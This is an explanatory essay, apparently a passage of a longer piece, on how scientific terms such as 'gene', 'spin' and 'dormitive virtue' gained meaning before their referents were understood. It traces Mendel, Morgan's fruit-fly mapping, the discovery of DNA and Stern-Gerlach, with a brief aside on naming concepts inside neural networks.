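# How scientific terms like "gene" and "spin" gained meaning before their referents were understood

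## What is a name for something known only by its effects?

Scientists regularly name a thing before they know what it is. Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909 for something unknown in the germ cells, and in 1925 physicists began to speak of the electron's "spin" to explain a doubling in atomic spectra. No one at the time could correctly describe what either word stood for. Both words are still used, and biologists and physicists now know a great deal about the things they name. Some words introduced in the same way turned out to name nothing, such as "phlogiston", which chemists used for a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. Philosophers have tried to explain how a word can refer to something its users cannot describe, and why it sometimes fails to. The question has recently come up for artificial neural networks, because some researchers propose to coin words for patterns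 inside them that they know mainly through what the networks do.

### Words and what they pick out

Suppose a dozen people in an office fall ill in the same week with fever and a cough, and somebody starts talking about "the Monday bug". Nobody has seen a microbe, but the phrase has a meaning, which is roughly what a competent speaker understands by it: the bug that is making people here ill. If one virus is causing the illness, that virus is the phrase's referent, and reference is the relation between the phrase and the virus. A speaker can understand the phrase without knowing which virus it refers to, and if the twelve people turn out to have twelve unrelated illnesses, the phrase has a meaning but no referent. The extension of a general term is the set of all the things it applies to. For "Monday bug", that would be every virus of the same strain, including those in cities that nobody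 from the office has visited.

A theoretical term is a word that a scientific theory introduces for something not directly observed. One sort is the placeholder term, which people introduce for whatever produces certain effects before they know its nature. "The Monday bug" is an everyday version. People usually hope a placeholder term will name a natural kind, a grouping that reflects a real division in the world and not only our interests. A strain of influenza is a good candidate, unlike "illnesses that began on a Monday", because its members share a structure and what a doctor learns from one patient's virus applies to the next patient's.

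A common way to introduce such a term is through what the philosopher Hilary Putnam called a causal description. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, gives its form: by "x" I mean the magnitude responsible for such and such effects. Putnam suggested that "electricity" may have entered the language this way. Saul Kripke, another philosopher of language, similarly suggested that "Neptune" may have been introduced as a name for the planet that causes certain discrepancies in the orbits of other planets.

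There are two competing theories of what determines a term's referent. Under the descriptive theory, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. "The Monday bug" would therefore refer to whichever organism fits what people in the office believe about the bug, or to nothing if no organism fits.

According to the causal theory, a term refers to what people first attached it to, through samples or effects, and it keeps that referent as speakers pass it on. Michael Devitt gives the example of "gold" in Routledge's *Reference* (1998). The word refers to everything with the same internal structure as the original samples, which means atomic number 79, whether or not a later speaker has heard of atomic numbers.

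### Shorthand, or a claim that something exists

A name for an unseen cause can be shorthand for a pattern in the data, or it can carry the claim that some unobserved entity or process exists. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) drew this distinction in psychology, where learning theorists of their day placed unobserved quantities between an animal's training and its behaviour. They called the first kind an intervening variable and the second a hypothetical construct, and thought that their colleagues were confusing the two.

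Electrical resistance is an example of an intervening variable from physics. To state a wire's resistance is to state only how much current a given voltage will produce in it. Physicists take the electron, however, to be an entity of some sort, and no list of instrument readings captures everything they mean when they talk about it.

The worked case in the paper is "habit strength", a quantity that the psychologist Clark Hull used to predict how strongly an animal would respond after training. With *H* for habit strength, Hull's equation runs:

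$$H = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\;e^{-jt}\;e^{-ut'}\;(1-e^{-iN})$$

Here *N* is the number of rewards, *w* their amount, *t* the delay before the reward, and *t′* the time between stimulus and response. The remaining letters are constants. An experimenter can set or measure all four variables, so asking whether habit strength really exists only amounts to asking whether responses depend on them as the equation states. If they do, habit strength exists "in the trivial sense that the law holds". The choice of what to name is also arbitrary. One can sort the four factors into groups in 15 ways, and naming the product of each group gives 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. Convenience is the only reason to prefer one set to another.

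Once a theorist adds that habit strength is a state of the animal's nervous system, the equation could fit every experiment and the theory could still be false, because the nervous system might contain no such state. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this added content "surplus meaning," a phrase they take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. They hold that the truth of the empirical laws is necessary for statements about either an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct to be true, but is sufficient only for statements about an intervening variable. For example, a physicist can assume that a gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics, add some assumptions about their size and elasticity, and derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. But the physicist cannot derive the existence of the particles from that law.

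The line is not perfectly sharp, since even shorthand can carry some risk of being wrong. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle. The two methods give the same answer as a matter of fact, not of definition. Anyone who uses the word "current" for both therefore assumes that they measure the same thing, without saying what that thing is.

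Trouble starts when a writer shifts from one use of a word to the other without notice. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of "libido". A psychoanalyst may introduce it as a general term for basic strivings, which is harmless. Some pages later libido flows, meets a dam and returns to earlier channels, and the analyst is using these properties to explain a patient's symptoms. MacCorquodale and Meehl object that the analyst never announced the claim that libido exists, and that the claim fits poorly with anatomy, since the nervous system contains no pipes with fluid in them. They do not object to libido being unobservable, since that objection would also rule out much of physics. They allow that some undiscovered neural process might have the formal properties the theory needs, in which case the talk of flow and dams would be a harmless metaphor. But they think this unlikely, and they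 ask that any hypothetical construct be compatible with what is already known in neighbouring sciences.

The meaning of "the Monday bug" can shift in the same way. When it is shorthand for "twelve people were off sick this week", it is accurate as long as the count is right. But once people use it to name a microbe, it may be wrong even if all twelve were ill.

### The dormitive virtue of opium

The most famous joke about names of this sort is much older, and comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. The play ends with a mock examination for a medical degree, in which a doctor asks the candidate why opium induces sleep. The candidate replies in comic Latin that it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a dormitive or sleep-inducing power, whose nature is to relax the senses. When a second doctor asks why physicians prescribe rhubarb and senna as purges, the candidate says they have a purgative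 power. Both answers delight the chorus. Hutchison explains in *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies* that Molière was mocking the late medieval scholastic doctrine of qualities.

The usual complaint is that the candidate's answer is circular. Saying that opium makes people sleep already implies that it has the power to do so, and repeating this in Latin adds nothing. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the candidate passes off an intervening variable as an explanation of the pattern it abbreviates.

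The notion of a dormitive virtue may still have content. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012), a French lecture text that defends the idea of causal powers, points out that the same words are a good answer to a different question, why it is dangerous to take opium before driving. Learning that a particular man had taken a soporific also partly explains why he fell asleep. It means the cause was something he swallowed and not the warmth of the room, and the next step is to analyse the opium.

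The name acquires real content when its users treat it as a hypothetical construct. Suppose a chemist of Molière's time had used "dormitive virtue" to mean a single component of opium that causes sleep. This claim would have implied more than any number of observations of sleeping patients. It would have predicted that the component could be separated from the rest of the opium, that a small amount of it would have the same effect as a larger amount of opium, and that its effect would vary with the dose. Any of these predictions might have been wrong. If opium had worked only through several ingredients in combination, there would have been no such component, even though opium would still have put people to sleep.

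The German apothecary Friedrich Sertürner began to work on opium in 1804 and, according to *Morphinan Alkaloids and Their Transformations*, called his first crude preparation *principium somniferum*, the sleep-bringing principle. The name described only an effect, but Sertürner had a preparation that he could purify and test. *The opioid receptor* (Fairbanks and Peterson, 2023) describes how he gave the new compound to rats, mice, cats and dogs and saw effects similar to those of opium. He then took it himself, along with three young men, and found that 30 milligrams produced a light euphoria, 60 milligrams fatigue, and 90 milligrams confusion and sedation. He renamed it *morphium*, after the Greek god of dreams. Physicians could give the drug in predictable doses, which the unstandardised tinctures of opium had not allowed.

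Sertürner still did not know what morphine was. Auguste Laurent worked out its chemical formula in 1847, Robert Robinson established its structure in 1925, and Gates and Tschudi confirmed that structure by synthesising the drug in 1956. Chemists and physicians therefore used the word for more than a century before any of them knew the substance's structure, and it would be odd to say that they began to talk about morphine only in 1925.

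The outcome only partly vindicates a believer in the dormitive virtue. Chemists went on to discover codeine in 1832 and thebaine in 1835, as *Synthetic opioids* records, so opium has several alkaloids (nitrogen-containing plant compounds) rather than a single active principle. One could also still ask, as Molière did of opium, why morphine makes people sleep. Pharmacologists answered with another placeholder, the opioid "receptor", meaning the site in the body on which the drug acts. Many at first assumed that all opioids acted on one common receptor. In the early 1970s researchers identified opioid receptors in nervous tissue using naloxone, a drug that binds tightly to them and blocks the action of opioids. Fairbanks and Peterson describe how pharmacologists distinguished three receptors, mu, delta and kappa, whose amino acid sequences were all known by the 1990s.

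### Words for what models do

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the model, and an activation is a number the model computes between input and output. A feature is an internal variable, often a combination of activations, that researchers treat as a unit. A machine concept is a regularity that a trained model uses and that may match no existing human word. Researchers can record every activation and still have no way to discuss what the model is doing, or to ask it for more or less of the same. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) therefore argue for new words, including words added to a model's own vocabulary. Two of their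 examples come from neural networks more generally. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern in the position for which human players had no concept. The other example is a single activation that correlated reasonably well with whether a text expressed positive or negative feeling, which its discoverers at OpenAI named the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would have reminded everyone that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one. A word for whatever lay behind move 37 would be a placeholder term, and at present nobody can tell whether it would name one pattern in the network or merely abbreviate the fact that the move looked strange. Hewitt and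 colleagues claim only that a new word lets people refer to a machine concept concisely, and they treat understanding the concept as a separate problem.

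## What did "gene" mean before anyone knew what genes were made of?

The first geneticists had no sample of a gene, unlike Friedrich Sertürner, who had a sample of morphine long before any chemist knew its structure. For decades their evidence was mostly counts, such as how many round and wrinkled peas a cross produced. They used these counts to predict the results of new crosses, and later to work out where on a chromosome a gene lay, while they still disagreed about what a gene was.

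### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a friar at Brünn in Moravia, crossed varieties of garden pea and reported on seven clear-cut traits in *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (1866). To study seed shape, he crossed a round-seeded variety with a wrinkled-seeded one, and the hybrid seeds were all round. He then grew 253 plants from these seeds and let them fertilise themselves, and the wrinkled shape reappeared. Of their 7,324 seeds, 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel called the round shape dominant and the wrinkled shape recessive. The other six traits gave ratios between 2.82 and 3.16 to 1. The ratio varied widely between single plants (one had 14 round seeds and 15 wrinkled ones), so the pattern was clear only in large numbers.

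Mendel found two sorts of round seed that looked alike. He raised 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 193 bore only round seeds, and the other 372 bore both round and wrinkled seeds, again at about 3 to 1. So roughly one round seed in three bred true, and the rest behaved like the original hybrids. Wrinkled seeds always bred true. The 3:1 ratio is therefore really a 1:2:1 ratio, with one true-breeding round seed and two hybrids for every wrinkled seed.

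Mendel explained these numbers by the germ cells, meaning the egg cells and the pollen. He assumed that a hybrid produces two kinds in equal numbers, one corresponding to the round parent (*A*) and one to the wrinkled parent (*a*), and that chance decides which pollen cell meets which egg. There are then four equally likely unions, which he wrote as fractions with the pollen above the line:

$$\frac{A}{A}+\frac{A}{a}+\frac{a}{A}+\frac{a}{a}=A+2Aa+a$$

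The two middle unions are hybrids, and their seeds look round because round is dominant.

If half of a hybrid's germ cells are of kind *a*, then crossing the hybrid with a pure wrinkled plant should also give equal numbers of round and wrinkled seeds, not three to one. Mendel made this cross with plants that also differed in seed colour. With the hybrid as the mother he got 57 round seeds and 53 wrinkled ones, and with the hybrid as the father he got 49 of each.

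In his closing remarks, Mendel tried to explain the two kinds of germ cell by proposing that the cells contain "elements". Where the parents' elements differ, the hybrid holds them together during its life and separates them when it forms its own germ cells. He offered this only as a hypothesis because he had so little data. *Mendel’s terminology and notation reveal his understanding of genetics* counts 157 uses of *Merkmal*, the German for "character", throughout the paper, but only ten of *Elemente*, all in three consecutive paragraphs. Mendel also shortened *A/A* to *A*, where a geneticist would now write *AA* to show that a pure-bred plant also has two copies. Mendel's counts of offspring are good evidence for a pair of differing elements in the hybrid, but later geneticists extended the idea of a pair to every plant.

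According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, Mendel was studying how hybrids behave, and he left it to experiment whether other species would follow the same pattern as peas. He did not claim to have found the laws of heredity that textbooks credit to him. When he crossed a white-flowered bean with a purple-red one, only one of 31 flowering plants among the hybrids' offspring was white, while the pea ratio predicted about eight. Mendel suggested that the purple-red might be a compound of two independent colours, so that white would appear only in plants that lacked both, which is one plant in 16. He admitted that his only support for this was the one very imperfect experiment.

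### Factors, and "something" in the gametes

Around 1900, three botanists working on plant hybrids, Carl Correns, Hugo de Vries and Erich von Tschermak, came across Mendel's paper. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* points out that they, not Mendel, formulated the "Mendelian laws". Biologists soon took the regularities Mendel had found in peas to be the basis of heredity in general.

William Bateson, the English biologist who named genetics, at first spoke mainly of characters that come in alternative forms. He later explained these forms by a "factor" in the gametes (egg cells and sperm or pollen). On his presence-and-absence theory, an organism shows the dominant character if at least one of its parent gametes had the factor, and the recessive character if neither did. A round pea would therefore have something that a wrinkled pea lacks. Many of Bateson's colleagues used "factor"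 more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a term for whatever made two gametes differ in the characters they passed on, with no particular theory of its physical nature. A breeder could use it to work out the ratios in a cross without deciding whether a factor was a particle, a chemical or a state of the whole cell.

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen named the factor the "gene". He had bred from the largest and smallest beans in "pure lines", each descended from a single self-fertilising plant. Within a line, large beans did not produce larger offspring than small beans did. The differences in size came from each bean's growing conditions, and the plants did not pass them on. Johannsen therefore distinguished the phenotype, what an organism is like, from the genotype, the hereditary constitution of the germ cells it came from.

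The existing words for a hereditary unit each implied a theory of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in his 1868 hypothesis of "pangenesis" that the body's cells give off tiny "gemmules", which collect in the sexual organs. In 1889 de Vries changed the theory so that the particles moved only within a cell and into its daughter cells, and called them "pangens", as *100 years of the theory of the gene* recounts. Johannsen took the last syllable of this word without the theory. In his 1909 book he wrote that "gene" should express "merely the simple idea" that "something" in the gametes can help determine a property of the developing organism.

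Johannsen called the word "fully free from every hypothesis" (translation reproduced in Today in Science History's *Wilhelm Ludvig Johannsen Quotes*). His own account was not quite free of hypotheses, because he says in the same sentence that the conditions in the gametes are separable and therefore independent, which breeding experiments could have contradicted. If all the traits of a parent had always stayed together, there would have been no genes in Johannsen's sense. But he left open what the "something" was and how it acted, and he allowed that a single gene might only "take part" in determining a property. *Queer Genes* contrasts this modest use of the word with recent studies of sexuality, which assume that a gene is a molecule that in some way determines behaviour or identity.

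Johannsen preferred to consider the genotype as a whole, and in 1911 he compared it to a complicated chemical structure. Roll-Hansen (2014) argues in *The holist tradition in twentieth century genetics* that this view provided a basis for criticizing the gene-centred chromosome theory that came to dominate the field.

### How to locate a gene without seeing it

Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students at Columbia University found out where genes are. They bred the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and in 1910 Morgan noticed a male with white eyes instead of the usual red. He mated it with red-eyed females. As *What colour are your eyes?* describes, all the offspring had red eyes, and the next generation had about three red-eyed flies to each white-eyed one, the same ratio Mendel found in peas. But all the white-eyed flies in that generation were male.

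The flies' chromosomes explain this result. Chromosomes are threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus, visible through a microscope when a cell divides. A female fly has two X chromosomes. A male has one X, from his mother, and a Y, from his father. If the gene for eye colour lies on the X and the Y has no counterpart, a male with the white-eye form on his single X has white eyes, while a female needs that form on both of hers. In Morgan's cross, the second-generation females all had red-eyed fathers, so each had at least one X with the red-eye form.

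Calvin Bridges, one of Morgan's students, tested this explanation using rare exceptions. If a white-eyed mother mates with a red-eyed father, the daughters should have red eyes, but occasionally one has white eyes. Bridges reasoned that the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, so the daughter received both, along with her father's Y. When he looked at the chromosomes of such flies, he found two Xs and a Y.

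Genes on the same chromosome are not always inherited together. In 1906 Bateson, Edith Saunders and Reginald Punnett had found pairs of characters in sweet peas that tended to stay together, a phenomenon now called linkage. Morgan found the same with traits whose genes lay on the fly's X chromosome. They stayed together more often than the 50% expected for unconnected genes, but not always. He proposed that the two chromosomes of a pair sometimes exchange corresponding segments when gametes form, a process called crossing over. An exchange is more likely to occur between two genes that are far apart.

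Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realised that these frequencies could serve as distances. In 1913 he published a map of six factors on the X chromosome. One unit of distance on such a map corresponds to 1% recombinants, that is, offspring in which crossing over has separated the two factors. These are some of his figures:

| Pair of traits | Recombinants |
|---|---|
| Yellow body and vermilion eyes | 32.2% |
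| Vermilion eyes and miniature wings | 3.0% |
| Yellow body and miniature wings | 35.5% |
| Vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings | 26.9% |
| Yellow body and rudimentary wings | 37.6% |

With yellow at 0, vermilion lies at 32.2. Miniature is 3.0 units from vermilion, so it must lie at either 29.2 or 35.2. The direct count for yellow and miniature was 35.5, so miniature lies on the far side of vermilion. The two shorter distances add up to within 0.3 of the longer one, as distances between points on a line should.

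The sum fails for rudimentary wings, which should be 32.2 + 26.9 = 59.1 units from yellow but gave only 37.6% recombinants. Sturtevant attributed this to double crossing over. If two exchanges happen between the same two genes, the second puts them back together, and the offspring look as if no exchange had happened. This happens more often over greater distances, so he calculated long distances by adding short ones.

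Sturtevant could not tell whether his map was true to scale, because crossing over might happen more often in some parts of a chromosome than in others. The map turned out to be very close to scale. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* compares data from early mapping of the X chromosome with the genes' positions in the DNA. The points lie close to a straight line, with an *r*² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

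### Were genes real?

Some critics said that geneticists merely restated their facts as "factors" and then juggled numbers to make this look like an explanation. Molière mocked a similar move in his joke about a doctor who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue." Morgan (1917), in *The Theory of the Gene*, replied that the ability to predict the outcome of new crosses would justify the hypothesis even if geneticists knew nothing else about genes.

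Morgan also argued that a gene cannot be just another name for a character. White-eyed flies also differ from wild flies in the solubility of their yellow body pigment and the number of offspring they produce, and they survive less well. These effects always appear together, so he attributed them to a single difference in the germ cells, with white eyes being the effect that was easiest to see. Conversely, at least three different genes produce white fowls that look the same. Morgan's group already knew of about 50 factors that affected the fly's eye colour, so a geneticist could not tell from eye colour alone which flies shared a gene.

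The critics' better objection was that one can explain anything by assuming enough factors. Morgan agreed, and called this the greatest danger of the method. Mendel's two-colour explanation of his beans was an instance of it. Morgan therefore demanded the same kind of evidence for each new gene as for the original ones. For example, when Bridges crossed flies with eosin (pinkish) eyes to a red-eyed stock, some flies in later generations had much paler eyes than eosin. He isolated the pale flies and showed by breeding, rather than just assuming, that a specific gene made the difference and was inherited like other genes. The red-eyed stock had carried this gene unnoticed because it has no visible effect on red eyes.

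Breeding experiments also undermined Bateson's presence-and-absence theory, which allowed a factor only two states. The Morgan group found a series of seven eye colours, from red through cherry and eosin to white. The genes for these colours all had the same pattern of linkage to other genes, so the group concluded that they were seven forms of one gene at one place on the chromosome. Geneticists could give up Bateson's account of what a recessive factor was and still map the factors.

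By 1917 the known genes of the fruit fly fell into four linked groups, and the fly has four pairs of chromosomes. Morgan wrote that this coincidence had helped to convince "a few of us" that genes really exist. Others still doubted that genes were separate units. In 1938 the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt pointed out that a gene's effects can depend on its position in the chromosome, and suggested that the chromosome acts as a whole.

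Morgan was more noncommittal in his 1934 Nobel lecture, saying that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious. For breeding experiments, he said, it "does not make the slightest difference" whether the gene is a hypothetical unit or a material particle, since geneticists can assign it to a place on a particular chromosome either way. He was right about breeding experiments, for which geneticists needed only the gene's location, but anyone who wanted to know how a gene acts in a cell had to treat it as a material thing.

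### The search for the substance

Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, set out what this material thing must be able to do. The cell must copy each gene whenever it divides, and the gene must have some effect on the rest of the cell. Muller was most interested in the fact that when a gene mutates (undergoes a lasting change), its copies have the same change. Whatever the gene was made of, its altered forms had to be as easy to copy as the original.

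In 1927 Muller reported that X-rays cause mutations. He irradiated male flies and mated them with females that had one marked X chromosome. The marked X carried a rearrangement that prevents crossing over, a recessive gene that kills any male who inherits it, and a gene for narrow "bar" eyes. The bar-eyed daughters had the marked X from their mother and an irradiated X from their father. When these daughters bred, half of their sons received the marked X and died. The other half received the irradiated X and lived, unless the X-rays had produced a lethal mutation in it. Muller could therefore detect a new lethal mutation by finding a bottle with no male offspring. Heavy doses raised the mutation rate about 150-fold.

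If radiation could hit and change individual genes, they were probably physical objects that could be studied physically and chemically. But the experiment did not identify what genes were made of. *Technology in scientific practice* also argues that Muller had narrowed the question in advance. He studied the effects of X-rays only as changes in individual genes because the Morgan group tended to treat a mutant fly as the embodiment of a mutated gene.

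George Beadle and Edward Tatum's 1941 experiments investigated what genes do in the cell, using the bread mould *Neurospora*, which can live on sugar, salts and the vitamin biotin because it makes everything else it needs. They irradiated the mould, bred from it, and grew about 2,000 strains from single spores on a rich medium. Then they moved a sample of each strain to the minimal diet. If a strain stopped growing there, it had lost the ability to make some nutrient, and they added nutrients to find out which one. They found three such strains. One could not make vitamin B6, and when they crossed it with normal mould, half of the spores inherited the defect, as expected if a single gene is responsible. A cell makes a vitamin in a series of chemical steps, each with its own enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction). This work led to the hypothesis that each gene is responsible for one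 enzyme.

Many biologists expected genes to turn out to be proteins, which seemed far more varied than DNA. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published evidence that pointed to DNA instead. They studied the pneumococcus, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia. Some strains have an outer capsule and form smooth colonies, while others lack the capsule and form rough ones. An extract from dead smooth bacteria could turn living rough bacteria into smooth ones, whose descendants were also smooth. Avery's group purified the extract until its composition matched that of DNA. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA (a close chemical relative of DNA) did not stop the extract from working, but preparations that break down DNA did. The purified extract worked even at one part in 600 million. The group still did not announce that genes are DNA, because a trace of some other substance might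 have been the active ingredient.

Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase approached the question differently in 1952. They used T2, a virus that infects bacteria and consists almost entirely of protein and DNA. Its protein contains sulphur but no phosphorus, and its DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur, so they labelled the protein in one batch with radioactive sulphur and the DNA in another with radioactive phosphorus. They let each batch infect bacteria. A few minutes later they used a kitchen blender to shear off the parts of the virus outside the cells, and a centrifuge to separate the cells from the liquid. About 80% of the sulphur came off, while most of the phosphorus stayed with the cells. The infected bacteria went on to produce new viruses, which contained about 30% of the original phosphorus and less than 1% of the sulphur. The separation was incomplete, but an impurity in Avery's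 extract could not explain this result, and the two experiments together were strong evidence that genes are made of DNA.

The double helix that James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 explained how DNA could do what Muller had required of a gene. Their model, which relied on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin, Maurice Wilkins and their co-workers, has two chains with four kinds of base on the inside. Adenine (A) always pairs with thymine (T), and guanine (G) with cytosine (C), so if the chains separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner. This process copies an altered sequence of bases as faithfully as the original. Muller was wrong, however, to think that genes reproduced themselves. DNA serves only as a template and needs enzymes to copy it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

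Molecular biologists later found that Mendel's wrinkled peas, unlike his round ones, have about 800 extra bases in the middle of a gene for an enzyme that helps make starch, so the enzyme does not work. Bateson was therefore partly right that wrinkled peas lack something. They lack a working enzyme, but they still have the gene in an altered form.

### Benzer's test

Classical geneticists had treated the gene as the smallest unit that could mutate, the smallest unit that crossing over could separate from its neighbours, and the unit that performed a single function. They assumed these were all the same unit, and their crosses were too coarse to show otherwise. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer made crosses fine enough to separate mutations within a single gene. He used T4, a relative of the virus that Hershey and Chase had studied, and a group of its mutants called rII. Normal T4 grows on two strains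 of bacteria, B and K, while the rII mutants grow on B but not on K.

To find out whether two rII mutations damage the same function, Benzer used the cis-trans test:

1. Infect K bacteria with both mutants at once. Each cell now contains two copies of the rII region, with one mutation on each. This is the *trans* arrangement.
2. Check whether the virus grows. If it does, each mutant supplies what the other lacks, so the mutations affect different functions. If it does not grow, both mutants lack the same function.
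3. As a control, infect K bacteria with a virus that has both mutations and a normal virus. This is the *cis* arrangement. The cell contains the same two mutations as before, but it also has one undamaged copy, so the virus should grow. If it does, the failure in the *trans* arrangement came from the lack of a working copy and not from some harmful effect of the mutations themselves.

The mutants fell into two groups, A and B. A mutant from group A and one from group B could grow together on K, but two from the same group could not. Each group therefore corresponded to a stretch of DNA with its own function. Benzer called such a stretch a cistron, after the cis-trans test.

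He then looked for crossing over within a single cistron. He infected B bacteria, on which every mutant can grow, with two mutants from the same group, and spread their offspring on K. Only a virus that had combined the undamaged parts of both parents could grow there, so Benzer could detect even extremely rare recombinants. Many pairs of mutants produced them. Both crossing over and mutation can therefore occur at many points within a cistron.

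Benzer concluded that the word "gene" had covered three units of different sizes. He named the smallest unit of mutation the muton, the smallest unit of recombination the recon, and the unit of function the cistron. He estimated that a recon was no more than about two base pairs long and a muton no more than about five, whereas a cistron contained hundreds or more. Only "cistron" came into some use, as a name for the gene in this functional sense.

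### The genetic code and split genes

Biologists still had to explain how a sequence of bases could affect the cell. In 1958 Crick proposed that the sequence is a code for the order of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. In 1961 he and his co-workers showed that three bases code for one amino acid, and that the cell reads these triplets without overlap from a fixed starting point. That same year, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei began to decipher the code by adding artificial RNA to an extract of bacteria. The RNA's only base was uracil (U), which RNA has in place of thymine. The extract produced a protein chain that contained only the amino acid phenylalanine, so the triplet UUU must code for phenylalanine. By 1967 biologists had a complete table of triplets and amino acids. They could now define a gene as a continuous stretch of DNA that codes for one protein chain.

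The definition held for about ten years. A cell makes a protein from a messenger RNA, which is a working copy of the gene. In 1977 virus researchers found messenger RNAs that each matched several separate pieces of DNA. The cell had copied the whole stretch, cut parts out of the copy and joined the rest. In 1978 Walter Gilbert named the discarded parts introns and the remaining parts exons. Split genes are normal in animals and plants, whose cells can often make several proteins from one gene by joining its exons in different ways. Some cells also join exons from different chromosomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that biologists had to abandon the idea that one gene, as a definite stretch of DNA, corresponds to one protein chain. They kept using the word "gene", whether or not it still had the same referent. The Human Genome Project counted about 23,000 human genes under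 a definition that covers only protein-coding sequences.

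## How did "spin" come to name a property of the electron, and does anything rotate?

The word "spin" suggested a tiny charged ball turning on its axis, whereas Wilhelm Johannsen liked the word "gene" because it came with no picture of what a gene was. The two physicists who published the idea of spin heard within weeks that the surface of such a ball would have to move faster than light. The word survived because the property it named explained measurements that had puzzled physicists for years.

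### Doubled lines

The atoms of a glowing gas emit light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as lines in a spectrum. An atom emits a line when an electron drops from one energy level to a lower one. In the early 1920s physicists labelled the levels with quantum numbers, which described the size, shape and tilt of the electron's orbit in Arnold Sommerfeld's extension of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The model worked well for hydrogen but did not explain why the lines of alkali metals such as sodium come in close pairs, called doublets. The yellow light of a sodium lamp, for example, consists of two lines at 589.0 and 589.6 nanometres. An alkali atom has a single outer electron around a core made up of the nucleus and the inner electrons. The doublets implied two energy levels where the model had one, and nothing about the outer electron's orbit accounted for the second.

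Magnetic fields raised a second problem. An electron that circles at speed *v* and radius *r* is a small loop of current, and so it acts as a magnet. The strength of this magnet (its magnetic moment, *μ*) is in a fixed ratio to the electron's angular momentum (*L*, its mass times speed times radius):

$$\frac{\mu}{L}=\frac{evr/2c}{mvr}=\frac{e}{2mc}$$

Here *e* is the size of the electron's charge, *m* its mass and *c* the speed of light. In Bohr's model, the angular momentum of an orbit is a whole multiple of ħ, which is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The magnetic moment is therefore a whole multiple of *eħ/2mc*, called the Bohr magneton. A magnetic field should then split each spectral line into three. Some lines do split this way, but one of the two sodium lines splits into four and the other into six. Physicists called this the anomalous Zeeman effect, after Pieter Zeeman, who discovered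 magnetic splitting.

Alfred Landé found a formula that fitted the anomalous patterns. He gave each level a number *g*, so that a field *B* shifts the level by

$$\Delta E = g\,M\,\frac{e\hbar}{2mc}\,B$$

where *M* measures how far the atom's angular momentum points along the field. An orbit alone would have *g* = 1. The lower level of the sodium lines has *g* = 2, and the two upper levels have *g* = 2/3 and *g* = 4/3. These three values reproduce the four lines and the six.

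To explain the formula, Landé supposed that the core of the atom also had angular momentum. According to Uhlenbeck in *Fifty Years of Spin*, the core of an alkali atom had to have an angular momentum of ħ/2 and a magnetic moment of one Bohr magneton, twice the moment expected for that angular momentum. No one knew why, but physicists who accepted the assumption could untangle very complicated spectra.

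### Two spots of silver

In 1921 Otto Stern, a physicist at Frankfurt who disliked Bohr's model of the atom, thought of a way to refute it. According to the model, an orbit in a magnetic field can tilt only at certain angles. Physicists called this space quantization, and many did not take it literally. According to *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment and the Electron Spin* (Pakvasa, 2018), Max Born, the head of Stern's department, had regarded it as "a kind of symbolic expression for something which you did not understand". In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, Born treated space quantization as an intervening variable, a shorthand for the data. Stern proposed to test whether it was true of real atoms.

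Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through a magnet whose field was much stronger on one side of the beam than on the other. A uniform field pulls the two poles of a small magnet equally in opposite directions, so the pulls cancel. In an uneven field, one pull is stronger, and the net force depends on how the magnet is tilted. The beam should therefore spread into a continuous smear if the atoms could tilt at any angle, but split into separate beams if only certain angles were possible.

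The magnet was 3.5 centimetres long, and its field of about 0.1 tesla changed by 10 tesla per centimetre. In 1922, after more than a year of work, Stern and Gerlach saw the beam split into two parts 0.22 millimetres apart. From this separation they calculated that each atom had a magnetic moment of one Bohr magneton.

Both results agreed with Bohr's model. An orbit with one unit of angular momentum should have three possible tilts (*M* = +1, 0 and −1), but Bohr had argued in 1918 that the middle one could not occur, because the plane of the orbit would be parallel to the field, which he thought might make the orbit unstable. The other two tilts would produce two beams, and the orbit's magnetic moment would be one Bohr magneton. Gerlach sent Bohr a postcard congratulating him, with a picture of the split beam, and Stern gave up his doubts about the model.

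Few people questioned this interpretation. Bohr himself asked Gerlach whether the results really excluded atoms at right angles to the field. Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest calculated that the atoms would need more than a century to line up with the field, although each spent only a fraction of a second in the magnet. They considered several explanations and found none satisfactory, but they did not suspect that Stern and Gerlach had measured something other than an orbit.

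### Pauli's two-valuedness

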